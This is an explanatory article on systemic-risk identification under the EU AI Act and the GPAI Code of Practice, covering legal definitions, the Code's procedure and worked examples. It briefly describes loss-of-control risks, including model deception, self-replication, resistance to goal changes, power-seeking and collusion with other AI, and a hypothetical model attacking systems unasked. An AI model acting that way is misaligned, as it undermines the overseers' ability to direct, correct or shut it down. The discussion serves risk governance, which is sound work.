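# Systemic risk identification and scenario modelling under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

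## The legal duty and the Code of Practice behind it

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Much of it concerns AI systems in particular uses, such as recruitment software or medical devices. A separate chapter applies to companies that build general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and many other products. The strictest rules in that chapter apply to the few companies with the most advanced models. These companies must identify the large-scale harms their models could cause and reduce the risk of them.

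In systemic risk identification, a company decides which systemic harms a given model could cause. It then uses scenario modelling to describe how each harm might happen, step by step, from the model's capabilities or tendencies to the resulting damage. The method for both tasks is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), not in the AI Act itself. The Code is a voluntary document that independent experts completed in July 2025, and most of the leading American and European developers have signed it.

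### Which models the duty covers

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A model is distinct from an AI system, which is the finished product built around it. The same language model may be part of a chat application, a search engine and a customer-service tool.

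Some of these models count as general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The main test is whether the model has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Comparing capabilities is laborious and open to dispute, so the Act adds a simpler test based on the computation used in training. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

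According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can amend the criteria for the presumption as the technology develops. A provider whose model meets the criteria can contest the presumption by arguing that the model's particular characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risks, the firm explains.

Training compute determines who bears the duty but does not indicate which risks a model poses. A systemic risk is one that is specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the Union market and can spread at scale through products built on a model.

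### Article 55 and the ways to comply with it

Article 55(1) requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make them misbehave); assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyber-attack. The second duty, in point (b), is the legal basis for risk identification and scenario modelling. It requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*).

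Point (b) requires providers to assess the sources of a risk as well as the risk itself. A provider that names "large cyber-attacks" as a risk must also examine what could cause them, such as the model's skill at finding software flaws or its access to tools. The duty covers risks that stem from a model's development, sale and use, so it begins before release.

Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to show that it complies until a harmonised standard exists. Harmonised standards are European technical standards written at the Commission's request. Complying with one will be the strongest proof, because it creates a legal presumption of conformity to the extent that the standard covers the duty. A provider that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

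Article 56 of the AI Act governs codes of practice. According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025), the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor of general-purpose models, and the AI Board, an EU-level governance body, must ensure that a code covers at least the obligations on providers of general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, the Commission now assesses whether a code does so, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result.

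The Code is non-binding, and signing it does not guarantee that a company has met the law. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state among its objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Signing gives a company an accepted way to show compliance with Article 55, which remains the binding duty.

### Who wrote it, who signed it and who did not

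The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security Chapter, which contains all the rules on risk identification and modelling, is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Its chairs were Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The vice-chairs were Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl, Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) puts the number of participants in the wider drafting process at nearly 1,000. After three drafts, the experts published the final version on 10 July 2025, and the Commission confirmed it as an adequate compliance tool about three weeks later.

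In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security Chapter and must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. The list is not broken down by chapter. Several signatories are smaller companies that may have no model with systemic risk, so probably far fewer than 21 firms carry out the Chapter's risk assessments.

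Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 1 August in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined to sign. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and they are not on the Commission's later list.

A company that refuses to sign the Code still has the same legal duty, but it must show in a different way that it has met it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. A company that doesn't sign must report its own measures to the AI Office and is expected to explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. It may also receive more requests for information and for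 access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

A signatory may withdraw at any time, and one that opts out of a chapter loses only the benefit of that chapter. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and signatories will have to decide whether to sign any updated text.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a different category defined by what a system is for, but not the rules for general-purpose models.

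Only the Commission supervises these models, acting through the AI Office. The Office can demand documentation, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The Office sent providers its first formal requests for information before the end of August 2026.

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The compliance guide RiskTemplate (2026) gives the same two figures for these providers. The percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

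### The assessment in four steps

The Safety and Security Chapter consists of ten Commitments, which divide into numbered Measures. Each signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a document that describes how it manages risk across all its models. Measure 1.2 then requires a full assessment of each model, in four steps:

1. **Identify.** The signatory follows a structured process to establish which systemic risks stem from the model, and develops scenarios for each one (Commitment 2).
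2. **Analyse.** For each risk on the resulting list, the signatory gathers information that is not tied to one model, evaluates the model itself, models how the risk could materialise, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. Monitoring after release feeds into the same analysis (Commitment 3).
3. **Determine acceptability.** The signatory compares each risk, and the overall risk, with criteria that it has set in its Framework, and leaves a safety margin for error (Measure 4.1).
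4. **Mitigate and repeat.** If the risks are not acceptable, the signatory adds safety or security measures and assesses the model again from the first step (Measure 4.2).

In the fourth step, the provider returns to risk identification. Suppose a provider concludes that its model would give unskilled attackers too much help with cyber-attacks, so it trains the model to refuse such requests and restricts access to vetted users. It must then identify and analyse the altered model's risks before deciding again whether they are acceptable, but it need not redo any part of the earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

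At a minimum, a signatory must complete the full process before it places a model on the market, and again when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for calling the risks acceptable has been materially undermined, for example after a serious incident or a large gain in capability. For its most capable models, it must also update its report to the AI Office at least every six months, with some exceptions, and each update is based on a fresh assessment. Between full assessments, the signatory runs lighter evaluations at predefined trigger points, such as a certain amount of training compute, and monitors how people use the model.

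Risk identification and scenario modelling cover all of the first step and three parts of the second: gathering model-independent information, modelling pathways to harm and making estimates based on that modelling. Model evaluations, monitoring after release, the decision on acceptability and the mitigations are separate subjects, though all of them depend on which risks the signatory has identified. The Commitments on analysis and acceptability apply to "each identified systemic risk", so a risk that a provider leaves off its list receives no scenario, dedicated analysis or threshold, at least until later evidence leads the provider to reconsider it. The exceptions are four risks that every signatory must treat as identified: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

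### How good the work has to be

How much effort the Chapter requires depends heavily on three terms, which Samwald and colleagues define in its glossary somewhat differently from their everyday meanings.

"Best practice" means whatever providers of models with systemic risk accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and mitigate such risks, so the companies set this standard themselves. "State of the art" means the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, which by definition goes beyond best practice. The glossary also mentions still more innovative methods beyond the state of the art but has no term for them.

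"Appropriate" has no fixed place in this ranking. A measure is appropriate if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A provider may meet that test with best practice, the state of the art or something newer, but an introductory recital adds that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless the provider can conclusively rule out systemic risk by less advanced means.

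The difference between best practice and the state of the art matters when practice lags behind research. If every large developer modelled biological risk with the same simple checklist, while a university group had published a clearly better method that no company had adopted, the checklist would be best practice and the university's method would be the state of the art. A provider that must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods could not defend the checklist by arguing that all its competitors use it. If the standard were only "appropriate", the provider could try that argument, but it would have to show that the checklist was enough for the purpose.

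Both standards occur in the part of the assessment that runs from identification to the estimate of risk:

| Task | Measure | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying systemic risks | 2.1 | A prescribed procedure, with no quality standard named |
| Developing scenarios | 2.2 | Appropriate, including in number and level of detail |
| Gathering model-independent information | 3.1 | Breadth and depth appropriate for the risk |
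| Modelling the risk | 3.3 | At least state-of-the-art methods |
| Estimating probability and severity | 3.4 | At least state-of-the-art methods |

A signatory thus has more discretion over how many scenarios it writes than over how it models them. It must also keep a record of why it relies on any particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or newer method to adhere to the Chapter, and be able to give those reasons to the AI Office on request (Measure 10.1).

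## What makes a risk systemic under the AI Act and the Code

The AI Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced AI models. In finance, where the term took hold, it means the danger that an entire system will break down, as when one bank's failure brings down others. Under the Act, a harm can qualify even if it sets off no such chain of failures.

"Risk" on its own means the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be (Article 3(2)). Under Article 3(65), which the Commission reproduces on its page European Commission's *Article 3*, a risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

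1. It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
2. It has a significant impact on the Union market. The impact may come from the models' reach or from harm, whether it has already happened or can reasonably be foreseen, to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large.
3. It can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build products on the model to the people who use them.

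The Code adopts the same three conditions as the "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk (Appendix 1.2.1) but does not explain them further.

### Specific to high-impact capabilities

The most advanced models set the standard for high-impact capabilities. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects this standard to rise as capabilities increase, so an ability that counts as high-impact today may be ordinary in two years.

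The Act does not define "specific". Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish three ways to read it, which can be called strict, graded and loose:

- On the strict reading, the whole category of risk must be absent from less advanced models. Help with cyber-attacks would fail this test, because older models also provide some.
- On the graded reading, the category may be old, but the level of risk (probability combined with severity) must be significantly higher in the most advanced models.
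- On the loose reading, it is enough that the risk arises from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if older models share them. Producing fluent text would count.

Suppose a novice who tries to make a toxin succeeds 1% of the time without help, 2% of the time with an older model and 10% of the time with one of the most advanced models. The risk is systemic under the graded and loose readings but not under the strict one, because the older model already helps a little. If the advanced model also raised the success rate only to 2%, the risk would be systemic under the loose reading alone.

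Hacker and colleagues would prefer the loose reading but conclude that the graded one prevails. The graded reading fits the Act's definition of risk and recital 110, which describes systemic risks as increasing with model capabilities. The Act also links high-impact capabilities to benchmark results and training compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough. The strict reading is weak because it would probably exclude most of the risks the legislators had in mind.

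Under the graded reading, a harm that old and new models cause equally often is not systemic, however serious it is. And when cheaper models catch up with today's best, a risk may stop being specific to the most advanced models although nobody has become any safer. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem".

A provider cannot use its safeguards to argue that a risk is absent. The European Commission does not accept existing or planned mitigations as grounds for removing a model from the systemic-risk class, because the model still poses the risks they address. Under the Code's glossary, the relevant versions of a model likewise include the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards.

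The condition also refers to general-purpose models, so the same harm can fall inside or outside the definition depending on which model contributes to it. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judge that ESM3, a model that designs proteins, could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. They call these judgements subjective and note that other researchers doubt such tools add much real-world risk. Training ESM3 took about 10^24 floating-point operations, ten times the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. But the Commission's criterion also requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text, and ESM3 works with proteins. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it at present. The guidelines do allow exceptions for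 models that miss the criterion but are still general, so ESM3's exclusion is not final.

### Impact on the Union market and spread through the value chain

A risk can meet the condition on market impact through reach or through harmful effects. Annex XIII of the Act, which guides the Commission when it designates models, gives some idea of what reach means. One of its indicators is 10,000 registered business users (Carey, 2025, *Regulating Uncertainty*).

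The meaning of "the Union market" is less clear. On an economic reading, a harm must affect trade or commerce. This has some support in the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the internal market. On a broader reading, the market includes the legal order that governs it, including fundamental rights. Hacker and colleagues favour the broader reading because the Act aims to protect fundamental rights and because Article 3(65) lists effects on them as a cause of market impact. They concede that the wording is not conclusive and recommend deleting the market condition. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has the same legal basis, but its concept of systemic risk has no market condition.

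The choice of reading probably matters less than it appears to, since few harms on a European scale have no economic effect. It would matter most for harms to dignity or privacy that affect many people but cost little money.

Hacker and colleagues call spread across the value chain "vertical" because a problem passes from a model into the services built on it. A biased model, for example, can distort hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. This condition fits a biological attack less easily. The attack itself does not spread through software products, although the model's ability to help an attacker may be available through many of them. The Code makes the fit slightly worse, because Appendix 1.2.1 applies the condition to the impact, whereas the Act's wording can also apply to the risk.

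### The six contributing characteristics

Appendix 1.2.2 adds six "contributing characteristics" that inform the decision on whether a risk is systemic:

| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk increases with model capabilities or may emerge at their frontier |
| Reach-dependent | The risk increases with the model's reach |
| High velocity | The risk can materialise quickly, possibly faster than mitigations can respond |
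| Compounding or cascading | The risk can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | The damage is permanent, or repairing it takes extraordinary effort, resources or time |
| Asymmetric impact | A small number of actors or events can cause disproportionate harm |

The appendix doesn't weight the six characteristics or set a minimum number, so two signatories could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same risk. The list suits sudden attacks and accidents better than slow social harms. An automated attack on hospital software might have all six characteristics. Bias in recruitment tools depends on reach and may be hard to reverse, but it causes harm gradually.

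The first row of the table lists capability-dependence as a contributing factor, which bears on the dispute over "specific". On the graded reading, every risk that meets the essential condition already increases with capabilities, so listing capability-dependence separately would be redundant. This supports the loose reading, but only modestly, because a signatory can also treat capability-dependence as evidence that a risk meets the essential condition, and because the Code must be interpreted in line with the AI Office's guidance, which favours a narrower view.

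### Five types of risk and four specified risks

Appendix 1.1 makes a separate type of risk out of each harm listed in Article 3(65), which gives five: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society at large. The types may overlap. The appendix also gives examples that signatories must draw on when they compile their list of candidate risks:

- major accidents and harm to critical sectors or infrastructure;
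- harm to public mental health, the environment or non-human welfare;
- harm to freedom of expression and information, non-discrimination, privacy or data protection;
- harm to economic security or democratic processes;
- concentration of power;
- illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content, including child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

These are only candidates. The signatory still has to decide whether each one is systemic for its model. For the four specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4, the drafters made that decision in advance, and Samwald and colleagues define their scope as follows:

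- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks come from enabling attacks or accidents. They include significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the potential impact, at any stage from the design of a weapon or material to its use.
- Loss of control means that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible origins include misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, self-improvement, resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking, and the autonomous creation or improvement of other AI systems.
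- Cyber offence covers enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. As with CBRN risks, it includes lowering barriers and increasing impact, for example by automating the discovery of software vulnerabilities or the writing of code that exploits them.
- Harmful manipulation means enabling the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets must be large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Long exchanges with a model, and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, are of particular concern.

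The wording excludes some related harms. Mass emailing of crude scams is large in scale but hardly sophisticated, so it probably falls outside cyber offence. A chatbot that worsens its users' depression without any strategic aim would not fit harmful manipulation, although a signatory would still have to consider it as a possible risk to public mental health. Loss of control is broader because its description sets no minimum level of harm.

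Three of the four descriptions refer to a significant increase in access to weapons, the power of cyber-attacks, or the ability to persuade and deceive, so they include the comparison that the graded reading needs. The description of loss of control does not, but several of the listed origins of this risk, such as self-improvement, require advanced capabilities.

### Large-scale discrimination

Suppose employers across the EU use recruitment tools built on the same model, and the model rates applicants with foreign-sounding names slightly lower than others with the same qualifications. Each decision is a small wrong, but together the decisions affect many people.

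The bias easily meets two of the three conditions. It spreads across the value chain because it passes from the model into every tool built on it. It also affects the market, even on the economic reading, because biased hiring keeps workers out of the jobs that suit them best and biased credit scoring restricts access to capital, as Hacker and colleagues point out.

It is doubtful whether discrimination meets the specificity criterion, because older and smaller models discriminate too. The strict reading therefore excludes the risk, while the loose reading includes it because the most advanced models can produce biased judgements. On the graded reading, the answer depends on whether the risk increases as models advance, and the evidence that Hacker and colleagues review is mixed. Some research found that larger models with suitable training show less explicit bias. Other work found that implicit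 bias, which appears in associations rather than open statements, increased with size in the Llama and GPT families. A comparison across many models found that bias varied with the model and the context, and that scale did not guarantee fairness.

Hacker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that large-scale discrimination counts as systemic. They argue that companies use the most advanced models more widely and people trust them more, so the remaining subtle biases do more damage. But wide use is a matter of reach, which Article 3(65) treats under market impact. A cheap, less capable model in the same number of recruitment tools could do as much harm. The argument is stronger where capability is the reason for the wide use, for instance if employers let a model make the whole hiring decision only because it has become good enough. However, the paper's abstract lists discrimination at scale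 among the risks that fall outside current definitions, so their own position is not entirely settled.

Appendix 1.3 of the Code, which lists possible sources of risk, includes "discriminatory bias" among a model's propensities (tendencies), but Article 3(65) of the AI Act requires a link to capabilities. A signatory that wanted to include discrimination would have to explain which advanced capability makes the bias more dangerous, while one that wanted to leave it out could cite the lack of such a link.

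Hallucinations, or false statements by models, are an even harder case on the graded reading because they tend to become rarer as models improve. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study that measured hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, both long superseded. The risk could still be higher in advanced models if their errors are more convincing and people act on them more often, but a provider would have to show this.

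Discrimination that does not meet the definition of systemic risk may still be unlawful or regulated. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess effects on non-discrimination, and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover recruitment software. However, the Code does not require the model provider to write scenarios for the risk or analyse it.

### Concentration of power

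The Code names concentration of power as an example but does not define it. The term could refer to at least two situations, which may fail to meet different conditions for a systemic risk.

In one scenario, a few companies control the models on which much of the economy depends. They could raise prices, favour their own products or cut off customers. This clearly affects the Union market, and the dependence spreads through the value chain with every product built on their models. It is doubtful whether the risk is specific to the models' high-impact capabilities, because dominance may come from distribution, capital or customer lock-in instead. On the graded reading, a signatory would have to show that customers are dependent because of the models' superior capabilities. On the loose reading, it would be enough for the dependence to arise from capabilities the leading models have.

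In the other, a small group uses highly capable AI to gain or keep political power. People who seize power have usually needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers, officials and engineers. If AI systems could do that work, the group would need fewer people who might refuse. This risk plausibly depends on capabilities that only the most advanced models would have, so it could meet the graded reading and perhaps even the strict one. It would gravely harm public security and democratic processes, and would very likely affect the market too.

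It is unclear whether this risk meets the value chain condition. The group's advantage might depend on keeping the best model to itself, in which case nothing spreads through downstream products. The Code counts a signatory's own use of a model as use, so a company cannot ignore the danger just because it would arise internally. But if the condition is read literally, a risk that depends on restricting access does not spread "across the value chain". A signatory could answer that the same capability is also on sale to governments and other customers, who could misuse it in the same way.

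Evidence is scarce in either situation, and no benchmark measures the probability of a seizure of power. For such cases, recital (g) of the Chapter invokes the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific data is not a reason to ignore a risk. It adds that signatories should consider current adoption rates and research trends when they identify systemic risks. A company therefore could not dismiss concentration of power merely because today's models do not make it likely, although the company might have a conflict of interest, since it could benefit from such concentration.

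### Uncertainty in the definition

Carey argues that the AI Act "institutionalises" uncertainty, making it a lasting part of the law instead of resolving it, partly because the law depends on scientific knowledge that does not yet exist. Carey compares this with EU fishing rules that set mesh sizes for nets so that small fish could escape. Scientists later questioned this approach because catching the large fish weakened the genetic stock. AI regulation lacks even an initial scientific consensus like the one behind those rules.

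The second reason is that the Act measures new models against past ones. High-impact capabilities are defined by what the leading models have already shown, and the compute threshold also reflects earlier models. Both standards can change, so a company cannot know far in advance what they will be, and neither indicates what harm a model might cause.

Carey also objects that the Act leaves private actors to determine what counts as systemic risk. The companies that create a risk help to define it, and Carey expects them to favour risks they can quantify and model technically over harms to fundamental rights. Finally, the duties apply to models, whereas harm usually occurs through the systems built on them. A chatbot based on a model with systemic risk may be subject only to transparency duties unless it falls into a high-risk category.

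The criticism that the line moves is sound, and the Commission's guidelines confirm it. The claim that the law leaves the content of systemic risk open is now only partly true. Carey's evidence came from the third draft of the Code, which listed risks to fundamental rights for "potential consideration". The final version makes them one of five types of risk that every signatory must consider, and it fixes four specified risks regardless of a company's own view of them.

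Much of Carey's argument still holds for every other risk. Recital (i) directs signatories who are unsure about Appendix 1 to the Act's definitions of "risk" and "systemic risk". But Appendix 1 is meant to make the definition of systemic risk usable, so a signatory unsure whether discrimination is "specific" is sent back to the word that caused the doubt. The reference to probability and severity helps a little because it supports the graded reading.

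### The case for and against a short mandatory list

Hacker and colleagues see a "fundamental rights gap" in the Code. The four specified risks mostly reflect the AI safety field's focus on extreme harm, and fundamental rights appear only briefly, under harmful manipulation. Providers can still identify discrimination and environmental damage as risks through the general identification process, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers and the AI Office will give them much attention. The European Commission's summary of the guidelines mentions risks to fundamental rights and safety alongside loss of control, so the Commission evidently thinks such harms can be systemic.

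There are good reasons to keep a mandatory list short. Providers must produce scenarios, modelling and estimates for every risk on it, for every model, even if they consider the risk irrelevant. Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may limit the models covered by Article 55 to spare smaller companies, provide a clear rule and direct enforcement at the most likely sources of harm. They do not extend this reasoning to the list of risks, but much of it applies there too. A short list also gives the AI Office something definite to check. It protects the four risks from the moving-target problem, because a signatory cannot drop cyber offence from its assessment by arguing that cheaper models have caught up.

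The drawback is that companies may treat the four specified risks as a complete list rather than a minimum. A company that has analysed those four thoroughly has an incentive to conclude that no other risk meets the definition, and the uncertainty about what "specific" means gives it a defensible argument. Adding discrimination to the list would remove that argument, but the drafters would then have to describe how the most advanced models make discrimination significantly worse, as they did for weapons and cyber-attacks. The research on bias is not yet strong enough for them to do that with confidence.

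## The identification procedure, step by step

Measure 2.1 of the Code requires a signatory to identify systemic risks in two ways. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call this a two-track approach. On the open track, the signatory works out which risks its model poses. On the fixed track, the signatory must include the four specified risks, whatever the model. Hacker and colleagues describe the result as a compromise. Participants in the negotiations disagreed over whether systemic risk should centre on extreme harms to society or cover other risks, such as those to fundamental rights, with equal concern.

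The fixed track therefore requires no work at this stage. A provider whose model has little knowledge of chemistry or biology shows how small its CBRN risk is later, in the analysis.

The open track has three steps:

1. **Compile.** The signatory lists risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic", starting from the five types of harm in Appendix 1.1.
2. **Analyse.** It examines the characteristics of each risk, such as its nature (the essential and contributing characteristics) and its sources.
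3. **Decide.** On the basis of that analysis, it identifies which of the listed risks are systemic.

The open track also has to catch harms that fall just outside the four specified risks. Harmful manipulation covers someone using a model to sway an election with personalised messages, but not a chatbot mistakenly giving millions of people the wrong voting date, because nobody is strategically distorting their beliefs. The signatory would have to consider that error on the open track, as a risk to democratic processes. It would also have to consider help with non-CBRN weapons there, because Appendix 1.3 lists the ability to acquire them as a source of risk but the specified risk does not cover them.

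A signatory must carry out identification even for a modest new model. The Code relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one, but only after the signatory has completed identification and foresees no materially different scenario.

### The information behind the list

Measure 2.1 requires the signatory to take three kinds of information into account when it compiles its list. One is model-independent information, such as research literature, incident databases and forecasts.

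Another is information about the model itself and similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. Samwald and colleagues define a similar model as one that the signatory assumes, from public or private information, to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. It can belong to a competitor, and it need not be a model with systemic risk. A near miss is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. For example, if a competitor's coding assistant deletes a hospital's patient records but the hospital recovers them from a backup, a signatory that has a similar model and knows of the episode should take it into account. Measure 9.1 requires signatories to look for such information by reviewing police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases.

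Usage data also belong in the identification step, because they could reveal a use that the company never planned, such as large numbers of people asking a coding assistant for medical advice. In July 2026 the AI Office told signatories that analysis of how people use a model can form part of monitoring after release and feed into the risk assessment, according to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* ("Brussels' AI Office draws red lines for risky models").

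The remaining kind of information comes from public bodies: the AI Office, the Scientific Panel of independent experts, and initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. The Code's example of such an initiative is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The information counts whether the body sends it directly to the signatory or publishes it. The panel has 60 members, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, and first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It is too early to say how much the panel will contribute.

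The Commission's statements may already affect which risks signatories need to list as candidates. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission said that providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm. According to Help Net Security, its examples included threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks. A signatory that left fundamental rights off its list would find it hard to claim that it had taken public releases into account. But under the Measure, signatories need only take such information into account, so the statement does not automatically make any fundamental-rights risk systemic.

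### Sources of risk

In the analysis, the signatory asks where each risk would come from. Appendix 1.3 lists 37 potential sources in three groups:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 14 | Offensive cyber skills; persuasion and deception; long-horizon planning; automating AI research; using tools; controlling physical systems |
| Propensities | 10 | Hallucination; discriminatory bias; "lawlessness", or acting without reasonable regard to legal duties; resistance to changes in goals; collusion with other AI systems |
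| Affordances and contextual factors | 13 | Access to tools and computing power; level of human oversight; number of users; ease of removing safeguards; vulnerability of the social environment; interactions with other AI systems |

The list is explicitly non-exhaustive. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers must also consider factors other than capabilities, such as a model's tendency to hallucinate or the degree of human oversight.

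Most risks require several sources at once. For example, a model that is very good at finding software flaws but has no network access can only describe them to its user, so the danger depends on who the user is. With tools and network access, it can exploit the flaws itself. If it also tends to pursue goals without regard to the law, it might break into a system that nobody asked it to attack, so the risk no longer requires a malicious user. If its provider can run thousands of copies in parallel, a single failure could hit many targets in an afternoon. A signatory that restricted access to vetted users would address the risk of malicious use but not the model's tendency to disregard the law.

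At least one of the sources must be an advanced capability, because a propensity or a large number of users cannot make a risk systemic on its own.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe the open track as starting from capabilities and how they are likely to appear in use, whereas the text of the Measure starts from types of harm and turns to sources in the second step. Starting from capabilities works well for finding what a model makes newly possible, such as a new kind of attack, but poorly for finding slow and diffuse effects that no single capability points to. A signatory that wanted a complete list would work in both directions.

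### A worked example: public mental health

For example, a signatory's conversational model might have 50 million users in the EU, many of whom talk to it every day about their private lives. Heavy use may deepen depression, delusions or isolation in some of them. Because this harm involves no strategic aim, it falls outside harmful manipulation and belongs on the open track.

**Compiling.** Public mental health is among the examples in Appendix 1.1 that signatories must draw on, so the risk belongs on the list of candidates. Leading AI systems also have wide reach, with at least 700 million people using them every week, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026). *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the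 EU added ChatGPT to its list of digital services under closer legal scrutiny, making it the first chatbot on the list.

Evidence of harm is scarcer. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the same international report as finding that, for the vast majority of risks, there is limited data on how common and how severe AI-related harms are. The report warns that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and memory, which is related to mental illness but distinct from it. The signatory would therefore depend heavily on its own records. It should have some, because Measure 9.3 requires it to report deaths and serious harm to mental health when its model led to them, or when it suspects this with reasonable likelihood.

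The signatory could not tell from raw counts whether the model causes illness. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the 50 million users (2.5 million people) have depression, and that the model makes one user in 10,000 (5,000 people) seriously ill. That is a grave harm, but it changes the total by only 0.2%, too little to notice. People who are already unwell may also be more likely to confide in a chatbot. The signatory therefore needs comparisons, for instance between people whom researchers randomly assign to more or less use, or between similar users before and after an update to the model.

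**Analysing.** The risk easily meets two of the essential characteristics. It affects public health, and it can spread through the value chain because companion apps, tutoring services and customer assistants inherit the model's conversational manner. It meets the contributing characteristics only in part. Harm to any one person builds up slowly, but a single update can change the model's behaviour towards every user overnight. Some of the possible harms, such as suicide, are irreversible, while others, such as loneliness, may pass.

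Several items in Appendix 1.3 are relevant: the capabilities to persuade and to process speech, misalignment with human values, the number of users, the vulnerability of the social environment, and inappropriate use, such as treating a general chatbot as a therapist. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, is not on the list, but the signatory can add it because the list is open.

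**Deciding.** What remains is whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Two careful signatories could look at the same evidence and disagree:

| Question | Reason to call the risk systemic | Reason not to | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the harm grow with capability? | Better memory, speech and persuasion deepen attachment | Stronger models may recognise distress more reliably, and people also grow attached to simple chatbots | Outcomes for people who use older and newer models for the same length of time |
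| Is the model or the product responsible? | The conversational ability comes from the model | App designers choose the persona and the reminders that bring users back | The same model in differently designed apps |
| Would the users have become ill anyway? | Symptoms worsen with use | Unwell people seek out chatbots | Random assignment to more or less use |

The first question matters most under the graded reading of "specific", which excludes a harm that old and new models cause equally. A signatory that accepts the loose reading can include the risk without answering the question.

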